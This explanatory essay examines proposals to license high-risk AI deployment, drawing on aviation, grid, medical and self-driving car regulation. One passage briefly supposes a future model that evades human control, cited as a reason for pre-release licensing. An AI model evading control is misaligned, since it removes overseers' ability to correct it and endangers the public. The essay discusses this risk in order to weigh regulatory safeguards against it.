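# Restricting High-Risk AI Deployment to Licensed or Experienced Developers and Operators

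## What a license to deploy AI would cover, and whom

A license is a government's permission to do something that is otherwise illegal, and it comes with conditions and can be revoked. Licenses and similar permissions are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed extending them to the most capable AI models. Other proposals base the requirements on where an AI system is used, such as a hospital or a power grid, or on who builds and uses it. These proposals share the idea that the most dangerous uses of AI should be open only to organizations or people with a license, an accreditation or a record of safe operation.

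*Certified Safe* (2024) records that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, spoke in favor of licensing before the US Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework for an AI law in September 2023. Opponents argue that it would entrench a few large companies and slow useful work. Much of the disagreement depends on details that the phrase "license to deploy" leaves open, starting with what counts as deployment.

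### Developing, releasing and operating

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) describes for lawmakers the stages of building and releasing a powerful AI system. First, someone assembles a cluster of thousands of specialized chips. A developer then trains a model on the cluster. The model starts as a structure of random numbers, and training adjusts those numbers using enormous amounts of data until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. The developer may then let customers use the model through a website or programming interface, or it may publish the weights, which are the trained numbers, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Once the weights are published, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model.

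Developing a model and putting it to use are separate steps, often taken by different organizations. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans is its operator, no matter who trained it. The European Union's AI Act has separate terms for the two roles, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists in a table. A "provider" develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. Elsewhere, "deploy" can refer to either role, so a license to deploy can mean permission to sell a model or to run one.

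Sometimes a company develops an AI system and uses it only in-house, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls internal deployment. AI companies already use models to write much of their code, and they are trying to automate AI research. The in-house versions can be riskier than the public ones because some will comply with any request, and some can change the company's software or start new training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them.

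A rule that takes effect on public release does not cover a developer's in-house use of a model. The AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but they also impose separate duties for in-house use, including confidential risk summaries every quarter. One of those duties, a review of the risks, applies when a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines the word. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would forbid developers to deploy models that break its rules. It counts a model as deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody, so a company could run a very capable system internally for years without the ban applying.

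European law, as written, is broader. The AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include a developer's "own use" under "putting into service". Another article exempts research and development before that point, but it is hard to tell when a system has reached it if the system's job is to do research. Kwon and Casper add that there may be no such point, since a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance without being deployed on any particular day. Requiring a license before training begins could avoid this problem, and *Frontier AI Regulation* considers such a license as a complement to one for release. However, developers would then need permission for research that may never hurt anyone.

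### What happens to someone without one

People in this debate conflate five kinds of official recognition. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what happens to a person or company that goes ahead without one.

| | What it is | Position of someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| License | Government permission, given on conditions and open to withdrawal | Breaks the law by doing the work at all |
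| Certification | A competent body's statement that the holder meets a standard | May do the work, but may not claim the title |
| Registration | A duty to tell the authority who one is and what one does, with no test to pass | Breaks the law until the notice is in; incompetence is no bar |
| Accreditation | Recognition that an organization or person is competent to do a defined kind of work | May work, but the work does not count where a rule calls for an accredited body |
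| Model approval | Permission to release one particular AI model | May not release that model, whatever other permissions the company holds |

Official titles don't reliably show whether a credential is a license, a certification or a registration. A "certified nurse aide" in the United States usually cannot do the job in a nursing facility without the certificate, so the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) classes the certificate as a license. Registered nurses are also licensed (Sunderman and Klarqvist, *State Regulation of Health-Related Occupations*, 2021), although in Minnesota, the state Sunderman and Klarqvist describe, "registration" protects only a title, and unregistered people may practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration also issues "type certificates" for aircraft designs, but a manufacturer needs one before it can produce and sell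 the design, which makes the certificate the nearest existing equivalent to approval of an AI model.

New York's RAISE Act requires registration in the strict sense. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) in New York, and renew it every two years. The state learns who the developers are, but not which systems they run in-house.

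### What "high-risk" means

The term "high-risk" covers two different dangers. The first comes from the setting, because even simple software can kill people if it makes a mistake on a power grid, in a weapon or in an operating theater. The second comes from what a model can do for anyone who has it. A general-purpose model that can break into a protected computer network, or help someone make a biological weapon, is dangerous wherever it is run.

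A license based on the setting where AI is used falls mainly on operators and covers small programs as well as large ones. A license based on capability falls mainly on the developers of frontier models. Since nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, proposals for capability-based licenses tend to use the amount of computation in the training run as a proxy. *Certified Safe* uses such a threshold and concedes that it may cover safe models. The threshold can also miss programs that are dangerous because of where they are used, since a narrow program that controls pumps or switches may need far less computation to train than a chatbot.

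### The life of a license

Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer applies before training and submits details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of the model's capabilities and proof that the agreed security measures are in place. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments, the regulator checks them, and a successful applicant receives a document that states where and how it may deploy the model. The scheme follows aircraft approval, in which manufacturers put prototypes through ground and flight tests. Drug approval has a slower final stage, in which a team at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes six to ten months to review clinical trial results.

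One license may cover every stage of developing and deploying a model, or each stage may need its own. In Smith's example of separate licenses, Microsoft would need one for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another before offering it to customers. He suggests that licenses require security against theft by outsiders or staff. The developer would also test the model at intervals during training and after release, and monitor its inputs and outputs for signs of dangerous use.

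License conditions do little unless someone can check that they are being met. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with access to real-time monitoring data. Grid companies must keep work schedules and staff certificates for three years or back to the last audit, whichever is longer, so that auditors can see who worked at which control desk. Under the California and New York laws, AI developers provide summaries of their risk assessments but keep the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides a way to check whether the summaries are accurate.

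Changes to a system after it is licensed are harder still to police. On the American grid, the usual reasons for a fresh review are a new control system, a relocated control center or a change in the area the company runs, according to MRO's *Organization Certification*, guidance from a regional reliability body. Those events are rare and visible. Kwon and Casper describe an AI system that passes an assessment in January, then is retrained daily and connected to new software through February. By March it may have quite different abilities, though no single change was large enough to report. An AI license would need a rule for how much a system can change before the license no longer covers it, but the laws Kwon and Casper studied largely let the company decide.

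A license can expire, or the authority can suspend it temporarily or withdraw it permanently. A license differs most from a certificate when it is withdrawn. Practitioners who lose a voluntary state certification may keep working without the title, as the National Governors Association notes, but those who lose a license must stop. Withdrawing a license does not remove products already distributed. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining 234 gallons. A company can more easily switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if the weights have been published, the copies people have saved will remain.

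### Who holds the permission, and on what proof

A license to deploy AI can cover a company, a model, an engineer or a user. The American electric grid offers an example of licensing companies. According to Texas RE, a regional grid body, a company that wants to run part of the transmission system must show that it has the tools, processes, training and procedures to do so reliably. Licensing a model would resemble aircraft approval, which applies to the design. Licensing engineers would follow medicine, where in 1889 the US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to require every physician to hold a license.

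For users, the usual proposal is vetted access, which limits a model or capability to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Rules for electric grid control rooms go further by requiring proof of competence. *Operating Personnel Credentials*, a mandatory standard from NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, requires operators at real-time control desks to hold a valid certificate. Staff without one may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk, who keeps ultimate responsibility for it.

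A company's good standing is weak evidence about its next model, and approving a model doesn't show that whoever runs it is competent. The grid rules therefore cover both the organization and the individual operator. They have no separate approval for AI models, and a commentator on the trade forum Energy Central notes that the grid's security standards, almost all of which predate generative AI, contain nothing for or against its use.

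A test can serve as the applicant's proof. Power-grid control-room staff take a three-hour multiple-choice exam for a certificate valid for three years, according to the training company HSI's guide, *Everything You Need to Know About the NERC Certification Exam*. The equivalent for an AI model is an evaluation, in which testers measure what the model can do and try to provoke it into dangerous behavior. Smith judged in January 2024 that the science of such evaluations was still in its infancy.

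An applicant can also offer a documented safety process as evidence, explaining in writing what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators require this written case for a model's release before development starts. The weakness is that a company can write an excellent document and fail to follow it.

A record of operation does not have that weakness, since it consists of things that happened, such as hours flown, patients treated or months without an accident. An experience threshold is a rule that requires a minimum amount of such experience. This is a problem for beginners, who need a record to get permission to operate but can't build one without that permission. In medicine, the solution is supervised practice. Sunderman and Klarqvist report that applicants for a health license in Minnesota typically pass an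 examination, graduate from an accredited school and work for a time under someone already qualified.

### Three applicants for one power grid

Suppose three organizations ask to run an AI that switches circuits on a regional power grid. The first is a leading AI company that has never run a grid. The second is a utility that has operated a grid for decades but has no track record with AI. The third is a start-up that has downloaded an open-weight model and adapted it.

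When a power line is close to overload, a grid operator can disconnect a line or transformer that feeds the congestion, or regroup the connections inside a substation, so that power takes other paths. This is cheaper than paying power stations to change their output. But according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), extensive switching moves the grid away from the fully connected state that engineers understand well and into less secure states. The number of possible arrangements multiplies with every element in a substation, which is one reason to want a computer's help. Researchers have trained AI agents to choose among these arrangements on simulated grids, as in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025).

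Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to repair first. But one expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did or why.

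That remark weakens the case for the utility, which otherwise looks like the safe choice. The utility has certified staff and a long record, but its staff built that record using conventional control software, and the utility could still face a new review if the AI comes with a new control system. The AI company can provide test results and extensive documentation of its model's safety, but it is new to running a control room. It would have to go through the full process of qualifying as a grid operator and find certified control room staff.

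The start-up has no record of either kind. The developer of its model takes no part in the application and may not know about it. If the start-up has altered the model substantially, it has become a developer itself. A license based on training computation might not cover the start-up at all, whereas one based on the setting would cover all three. The start-up may have the best switching program of the three. A trial on a simulated grid could reveal that, but a rule requiring five years of safe operation would exclude the start-up before anyone ran the trial.

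## The view that permission should be earned by safe operation

Supporters of experience thresholds argue that even a good AI program needs someone who can notice when it goes wrong, stop it and work out why. They say the best evidence that an organization can do this is that it has done so before.

Thomas Dietterich argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that powerful technology magnifies human failings. An angry man with only his fists can't hurt many people, but with a machine gun he can kill hundreds in minutes. AI is moving into cars, operating rooms, policing, infrastructure and weapons, where a user's mistake or a software fault could be catastrophic. Because a human organization decides what each AI system is for and how far to trust it, the people and the AI have to be safe together. Researchers call organizations that have run hazardous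 technology for long periods with very few serious accidents high-reliability organizations. Dietterich concludes that in dangerous settings the people and the AI must together work as a high-reliability organization, and that only organizations that maintain high reliability should deploy AI at all.

Dietterich is blunter in his lecture slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, where he rules out deployment "unless we can ensure that the human organization is highly reliable". That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy, but he names no regulator to judge the proof. A licensing system based on his condition would need inspectors who could tell whether an organization had avoided accidents through reliability or luck.

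### Five habits

In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied how the operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid avoided accidents. Karl Weick and two colleagues later summarized the findings as five habits, which Dietterich adopts.

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has yet seen. They report every mistake, study near misses, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
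- Reluctance to simplify. The organization hires people with unusual backgrounds, rotates their jobs and holds adversarial reviews, so that any odd event gets more than one explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations. A small group always knows what the system is doing, and keeps checking whether the known inputs explain its behavior.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises. They practice combining familiar procedures in new ways and forming improvised teams at short notice.
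- Loose structure. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work. The slides call this habit deference to expertise: in a crisis, authority passes to whoever can solve the problem, whatever their rank.

Preoccupation with failure is hard to reconcile with a license that rewards a clean record. A company that reports every near miss will have more incidents on file than one that reports nothing, so a regulator that simply counts incidents will favor the second company. The regulator could instead examine how the organization behaves, which is closer to what Dietterich has in mind but much harder than counting hours and accidents.

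Dietterich's main example comes from *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with the autonomous defense system Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Dietterich's slides, both the crew and the system misidentified the airliner as an attacker despite its transponder signal. *Robust human organizations* (2019), a fuller version of Dietterich's argument on AIhub, reports that the Navy responded by overhauling Aegis crew training and adopting many high-reliability practices. Scharre concludes that an organization needs to be highly reliable before it can use an autonomous weapon safely.

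The Vincennes case is good evidence that experience with older technology doesn't automatically carry over to new technology, since the Navy had been running warships for generations. It is weaker evidence that the five habits work, because Dietterich gives no accident figures for Aegis ships before and after the overhaul. Inexperience seems to have mattered directly in another case from the slides, in which a Patriot missile battery mistook a returning British fighter jet for an incoming missile. The crew was new, the equipment was unfamiliar and the radio link to other teams had broken down. The crew trusted the system and fired, killing two people.

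Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against treating a safety culture as something an organization can install, like an operating system. It grows out of the organization's history and the way power works inside it. Freedom to raise a concern does little good unless managers have agreed beforehand to act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, and NASA launched anyway. A company can put all five habits on paper without practicing them, so watching it at work is one of the few ways to find out whether it has them. This is probably the best reason to ask for a record of safe operation.

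### Jobs for which nobody qualifies

Dietterich also argues that AI should not be used in some settings, because no organization could be reliable there. He compares two uses of face recognition.

South Wales Police published results from 15 public events where it used face recognition. The force caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of the alarms were wrong. This is typical, because a force that wants to catch every wanted person has to set the software to report even weak matches. At a public event, the police can cope with this by having a person check each alarm, looking for patterns in the errors, and keeping the list of warrants and the library of photographs in order. Dietterich doesn't know what procedures the force used, and claims only that adequate ones are easy to imagine.

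Some people have proposed adding face recognition to American police officers' body cameras. An officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm that is probably false, and Dietterich finds it hard to imagine any organizational design that would help.

The software could be identical in the two cases, so a regulator would have to grant permission to a particular organization for a particular job. For some jobs, no organization should get a permit. A regulator that followed Dietterich would refuse the body camera even to a police force with a spotless thirty-year record. Regulators who merely preferred experienced operators would overlook such jobs, because they would be assuming that some operator qualifies.

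Dietterich would also have the AI watch the team for overconfidence and complacency, and would let it halt the work, as any member of a high-reliability organization can. In his slides, he graded the AI systems of the time D for explaining anomalies and F for improvising solutions, which left those tasks to people. The grades predate today's AI agents. If AI can now do more of this work, the demands on people may ease somewhat, but they would still have to decide when to rely on its judgment.

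### When use runs ahead of understanding

A spotless safety record with one technology is poor evidence about another that nobody understands yet. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) use the term "knowledge gap" for the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. The gap is small for a poorly understood invention that stays in the laboratory, because hardly anyone depends on it, but it becomes large if a thousand hospitals adopt the invention.

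They combine the gap with the amount of energy in the system that the AI is part of, since energy limits how much physical damage an accident can do. Their table, adapted from earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues, gives the same ratings for a low and a medium gap, so the two share a column here.

| Energy of the system | Low or medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|
| High: nuclear power, space travel, some chemical plants | High damage, reaching bystanders | Catastrophic damage, reaching future generations |
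| Medium: transport, mining, small factories | Medium damage, reaching bystanders | High damage, reaching future generations |
| Low: household appliances, computers | Low damage, reaching staff and users | Medium damage, reaching future generations |

By these ratings, a badly understood technology on the roads can do as much damage as a well-understood one in a nuclear plant, and to people further removed from it. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they help explain why experience matters. Technologies tend to fail less often and less badly as they mature, which Williams and Yampolskiy attribute to growing understanding. But a company can expand its use of a technology faster than it learns about it. Granting permission in stages is a way to prevent this, because each stage lets use grow only about as far as the previous one has taught people what to expect. By the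 same logic, an operator that switches to a substantially new model should drop back a stage, because people know less about what to expect from it.

Energy is a doubtful measure of how dangerous software is, because a computer counts as a low-energy system even though a program running on one might shut down a hospital or a pipeline. Williams and Yampolskiy address this by rating each thing the AI controls, so an AI in charge of a chemical plant gets the plant's rating. Their method is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because its developer can't list everything customers will connect it to.

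### The objection that accidents are normal

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways too complex for operators to follow, and the systems are "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that an assembly line is more forgiving because a few seconds pass between steps and an operator can see something going wrong.

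On this theory, management can't prevent such accidents, because reducing either complexity or tight coupling makes the other worse. Letting many people decide for themselves loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while concentrating decisions at the top does the reverse. The political scientist Scott Sagan supported Perrow in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of close calls with American nuclear weapons. He argued that backup systems can cause accidents of their own, and that people in large organizations have reasons to conceal the errors that a high-reliability organization is supposed to study. If Perrow and Sagan are right, operators who earn a license by running such a system safely have simply not had their accident yet.

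Researchers who study high-reliability organizations answer that some organizations are both centralized and decentralized. Their staff make decisions on the spot, while shared training and culture keep those decisions consistent. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarize, try to reconcile the two theories by considering time. An accident may be inevitable eventually, but that matters little if it would take longer than the plant's working life to occur.

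Meanwhile, a good safety record makes people in the organization complacent, and they find shortcuts that save time and do no visible harm. What they do gradually departs from what the manual says, which Scott Snook, who studied accidents of this kind, called "practical drift." The drift may go unnoticed in routine work because different groups can follow their own habits without getting in one another's way. When an emergency or a special mission then requires them to work closely together again, they no longer can. The system becomes too complex for them to follow, and the accident that Perrow predicted happens.

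This account is plausible, but it makes the theory of high reliability difficult to test. When a high-reliability organization has an accident, its defenders can always say that it had stopped being one, but a regulator needs to know that before the accident.

Drift also makes an accident-free record weaker evidence of safety, because a drifting organization can, with luck, go five years without an accident, just as a careful one can. Kroll and colleagues call this process "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because they have seen nothing bad result from it. Licenses based on experience should therefore expire, and inspectors should compare daily practice with written procedure as well as counting accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy also recommend keeping a non-AI backup for systems that nobody can switch off and whose errors are hard to correct.

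### Two engines over an ocean

Aviation regulators have used numerical limits to apply the idea of earned permission. A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other. From 1953, US rules generally kept such planes within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. As engines improved, the FAA allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, under a scheme known as ETOPS, originally short for "extended twin-engine operations". The aircraft and the airline each need approval.

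The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) ties an airline's approval to its experience with a particular combination of airframe and engine. An airline with little or no such experience may get approval for 75 or 90 minutes. For 120 minutes, it should have flown that combination for 12 consecutive months. For 180 minutes, it should have flown 120-minute routes for 12 consecutive months. The FAA can shorten these periods, for instance if the airline has done well with a related engine, or lengthen them if the planes have not yet been through heavy maintenance.

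For the aircraft, the standard test is the record of every plane of that type in the world. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the engines must first have run for at least 250,000 hours in total. The rate at which they shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months, must then be no more than:

- 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, with a list of fixes that would bring it down to 0.02
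- 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours for routes up to 180 minutes
- 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours for anything longer

The shutdown rate is a good measure because single shutdowns are rarely disasters, happen often enough to count, and bear directly on the main danger, which is losing the second engine on the way to the airport. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, each engine fails once in 50,000 hours. If the two engines fail independently, the chance that one fails in a given hour is 2 × 0.00002, and the chance that the other fails during the next three hours is 3 × 0.00002. The product is one double failure in about 400 million hours of flying. But failures aren't always independent, since a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines can disable both, so ETOPS also sets demanding maintenance rules.

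These rules posed a problem for Boeing, which wanted its new 777 to have 180-minute approval on the day it entered service. Nobody had flown passengers on a 777, so there was no record to examine. The FAA acknowledged that a period of airline service had usually been necessary to expose problems that certification missed. But several recent aircraft had been reliable from the start, and the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) let Boeing replace service with five other things:

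1. Boeing had to design the propulsion system to prevent shutdowns. Earlier designers had concentrated on making sure that the plane could survive one.
2. It had to design out the known causes of shutdowns and diversions on previous aircraft.
3. It had to run an engine through 3,000 cycles, each standing for a flight, and fly a complete airplane 1,000 times in conditions like those of an airline.
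4. The failures in those tests had to be no worse, in number and kind, than the FAA would expect from twins that already had 180-minute approval.
5. Boeing had to fix every problem that could affect the safety of long flights, and show that each fix worked.

The figure of 3,000 cycles came from experience with earlier twin-engine aircraft, on which 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had appeared by that point. Two of the seven parties who commented on the plan still opposed 180-minute approval for an aircraft with no airline service. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 if the engine used new technology. The FAA disagreed. It conceded that none of the five elements would be enough alone, but held that together they were an acceptable substitute for airline service.

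Boeing's 777 test plane made more than 1,000 flights between October 1994 and May 1995. Norris reported in the trade outlet FlightGlobal that the tests included three hours on one engine and 90 cycles in which United Airlines simulated its normal operations. The FAA gave its approval at the end of May, shortly before United's first passenger flight. The plane was the first to receive such clearance before entering service, according to the Associated Press' *Boeing 777 Clears Key Hurdle*.

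The exception later became a rule. A manufacturer can now win approval through testing alone, or combine most of the tests with just 15,000 engine-hours of service. An airline can skip the year of waiting if it documents its procedures, shows that they work and completes a flight with the FAA watching. The FAA says that most ETOPS approvals since it introduced this faster route have used it. So even in the field that seems to fit the idea of earned permission best, most applicants no longer earn it by building up operating experience.

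Boeing still depended on experience, but it was the industry's rather than its own. It could replace service with testing because other companies' planes had already shown what goes wrong with jet engines, and how soon. Relying on experience with other aircraft can also go badly. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, Kroll and colleagues write, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Regulators of AI have no equivalent of the 99% figure, and less reason to expect a new model to fail in the same ways as the last one. Until that changes, it is hard to say how much testing should count as a year of safe operation.

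### Driverless cars and trucks

California allows a manufacturer to deploy driverless vehicles commercially only after testing them first with a safety driver behind the wheel and then without one. Under rules the state adopted on April 28, 2026, the manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before advancing, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per phase. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The new rules don't change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

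California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Statistical research suggests that proving safety on the road could take hundreds of millions of miles, so the minimum makes more sense as time to find common faults and see how a company handles them. The DMV will also collect data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. Like engine shutdowns, these events are usually harmless and frequent enough to measure, but nobody has yet tied them to a limit as precise as the FAA's.

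Heavy trucks are still at the first stage of California's permit process. Until 2026, the state did not allow driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds on its roads. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test them in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed. By late September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver still at the wheel, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026). The route is about 220 miles, so if Kodiak drove only this route, it would need about 2,300 one-way trips to reach the next stage. The rules also keep these trucks off most local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, a restriction that the California DMV's *Final Statement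 of Reasons* connects with protecting residential areas.

A system that grants permission in stages also has to be able to withdraw it. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had reached the highest stage. In October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, leaving it only its permit to test with a safety driver. The DMV judged the vehicles unsafe and said that the company had misrepresented safety information.

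All those miles had not prepared the car for one unusual sequence of events. They were also no guide to how openly the company would deal with its regulator after an accident, which was half the reason for the suspension. Openness about mistakes is closer to the five habits than to mileage. The 2026 rules give the DMV more options short of suspension, including limits on a company's fleet size, operating area, speed and the weather in which it may drive. Police can also report a driverless vehicle's traffic violations, and Sidley explains that the manufacturer then has 72 hours to notify the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger to others.

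Britain judges the vehicle and the company without requiring a minimum number of miles driven. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The Act bases its safety standard on careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for each authorized vehicle, and it must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. Journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for the driving also need a licensed operator. Experience would presumably help a company show its competence, but a newcomer with other convincing evidence isn't refused for lack of mileage.

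### A trial of licensing by habits

The FDA once tried something close to Dietterich's test on companies that make medical software. The agency normally reviews medical devices one product at a time, which suits software badly because developers update it often. In 2017 it began a pilot called Precertification with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche. The FDA would first assess the developer, looking at how it handled patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility and cybersecurity, and whether it looked for problems before they hurt anyone. A company that passed could then release lower-risk software with a shorter review or none, while the FDA monitored how the products performed in use.

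The pilot ended in 2022 without becoming a permanent program. The FDA concluded that it could not put the approach into practice without new legislation. US law required the agency to judge devices, even when a company had good practices. The pilot left open whether companies that score well on such an assessment go on to make safer software.

### How newcomers get in

If a rule required experience but gave newcomers no way to gain it, only operators who already had experience when it took effect could qualify. Each of the schemes already in use avoids this with an early stage that requires little or no track record. An airline new to an aircraft starts with routes that stay closer to an airport. A driverless-car company needs no previous miles to apply for a permit to test with a safety driver, although California's earlier rules required it to prove that it could pay $5 million in damages,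 according to the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*. Trainee doctors and trainee grid operators work under someone who already holds the credential.

The arrangement depends on the supervisor being able to step in, but supervisors of automated systems may not be able to. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognize a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Footage from inside the car showed lapses in the safety driver's ability to act as a backstop, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation because they grow complacent and lose track of what is going on when they are not actively in control. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position who is blamed when a larger system fails. If they are right, a supervised stage can include thousands of uneventful hours with little actual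 supervision.

Supervision is likely to work better when the human keeps doing the job. On a power grid, an AI could begin by recommending which circuits to switch while a certified operator decides and acts. The operator stays in practice, and each rejected recommendation adds to a record that an inspector can study. The AI could later switch circuits itself on a small part of the network at quiet times, and go back to recommending after any substantial retraining. This would not suit every kind of AI, since a developer that publishes a model's weights can't keep the model under supervision. It would also leave newcomers dependent on established operators, who may not want to train a competitor. Of the three applicants for the power grid, the utility would get the first permit under this view, for an AI that only advises its certified staff. The AI company and the start-up would have to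 build up a record under an established operator before either could run its own control room.

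## The view that governments should license AI companies and their models

Supporters of government licensing want developers to show that a powerful model is safe before they release it, and in some proposals before they train it. An operator can build a safety record only by running the system, which is a bad way to learn about a danger that could kill thousands of people the first time it appears, such as a model that helps someone make a new biological weapon or one that evades human control.

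A license requirement applies before any harm occurs, while courts act too late for harm on this scale. A judge can award damages after a disaster, but no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. *Frontier AI Regulation* makes a similar point about fines, which a regulator imposes only after a company has broken the rules.

Developers may also accept more risk than the public would. *Certified Safe* argues that developers and their users get most of the benefits of a powerful model while everyone bears the risks, and that competition favors companies that cut testing short. OpenAI reportedly pressed its safety team to rush tests of one model to meet a launch date.

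The drug industry came to need government permission to sell new products after people were harmed. In 1937, a medicine that its manufacturer had tested only for flavor, appearance and fragrance killed more than 100 Americans. A year later Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required trials of whether drugs worked. Supporters of licensing want governments to pass similar laws for AI before deaths prompt them to.

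### Who wanted licenses in 2023, and who wants them now

Jason Matheny told a Senate hearing on military AI in April 2023 that "we need a licensing regime". He wanted the government to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to require guarantees of security before deployment. The next month, Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. Under the framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published that September, a licensed company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report harmful incidents. The regulator could audit any company that applied for a license.

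Altman has since come out against government approval of models. *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he went to Washington in June 2026 to argue against it and to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing program. That same month, Fortune (2026) described federal vetting of the first users of an OpenAI model as "an improvised licensing regime".

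By September OpenAI wanted some kind of binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company had called for independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company also backed a measure that would make AI companies submit their technology to outside safety reviews. A pre-deployment gate is a license only if the government can block a model's release. If a developer merely has to complete an evaluation, it can still release a model that did badly.

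In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley also introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying their most advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation program.

*Frontier AI Regulation* described licensing as suitable only for the most dangerous AI activities, and only if other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. A summary by three of its co-authors left open whether licensing was justified or feasible at the time. They also disclosed that some of their co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and called suspicion of bias "healthy".

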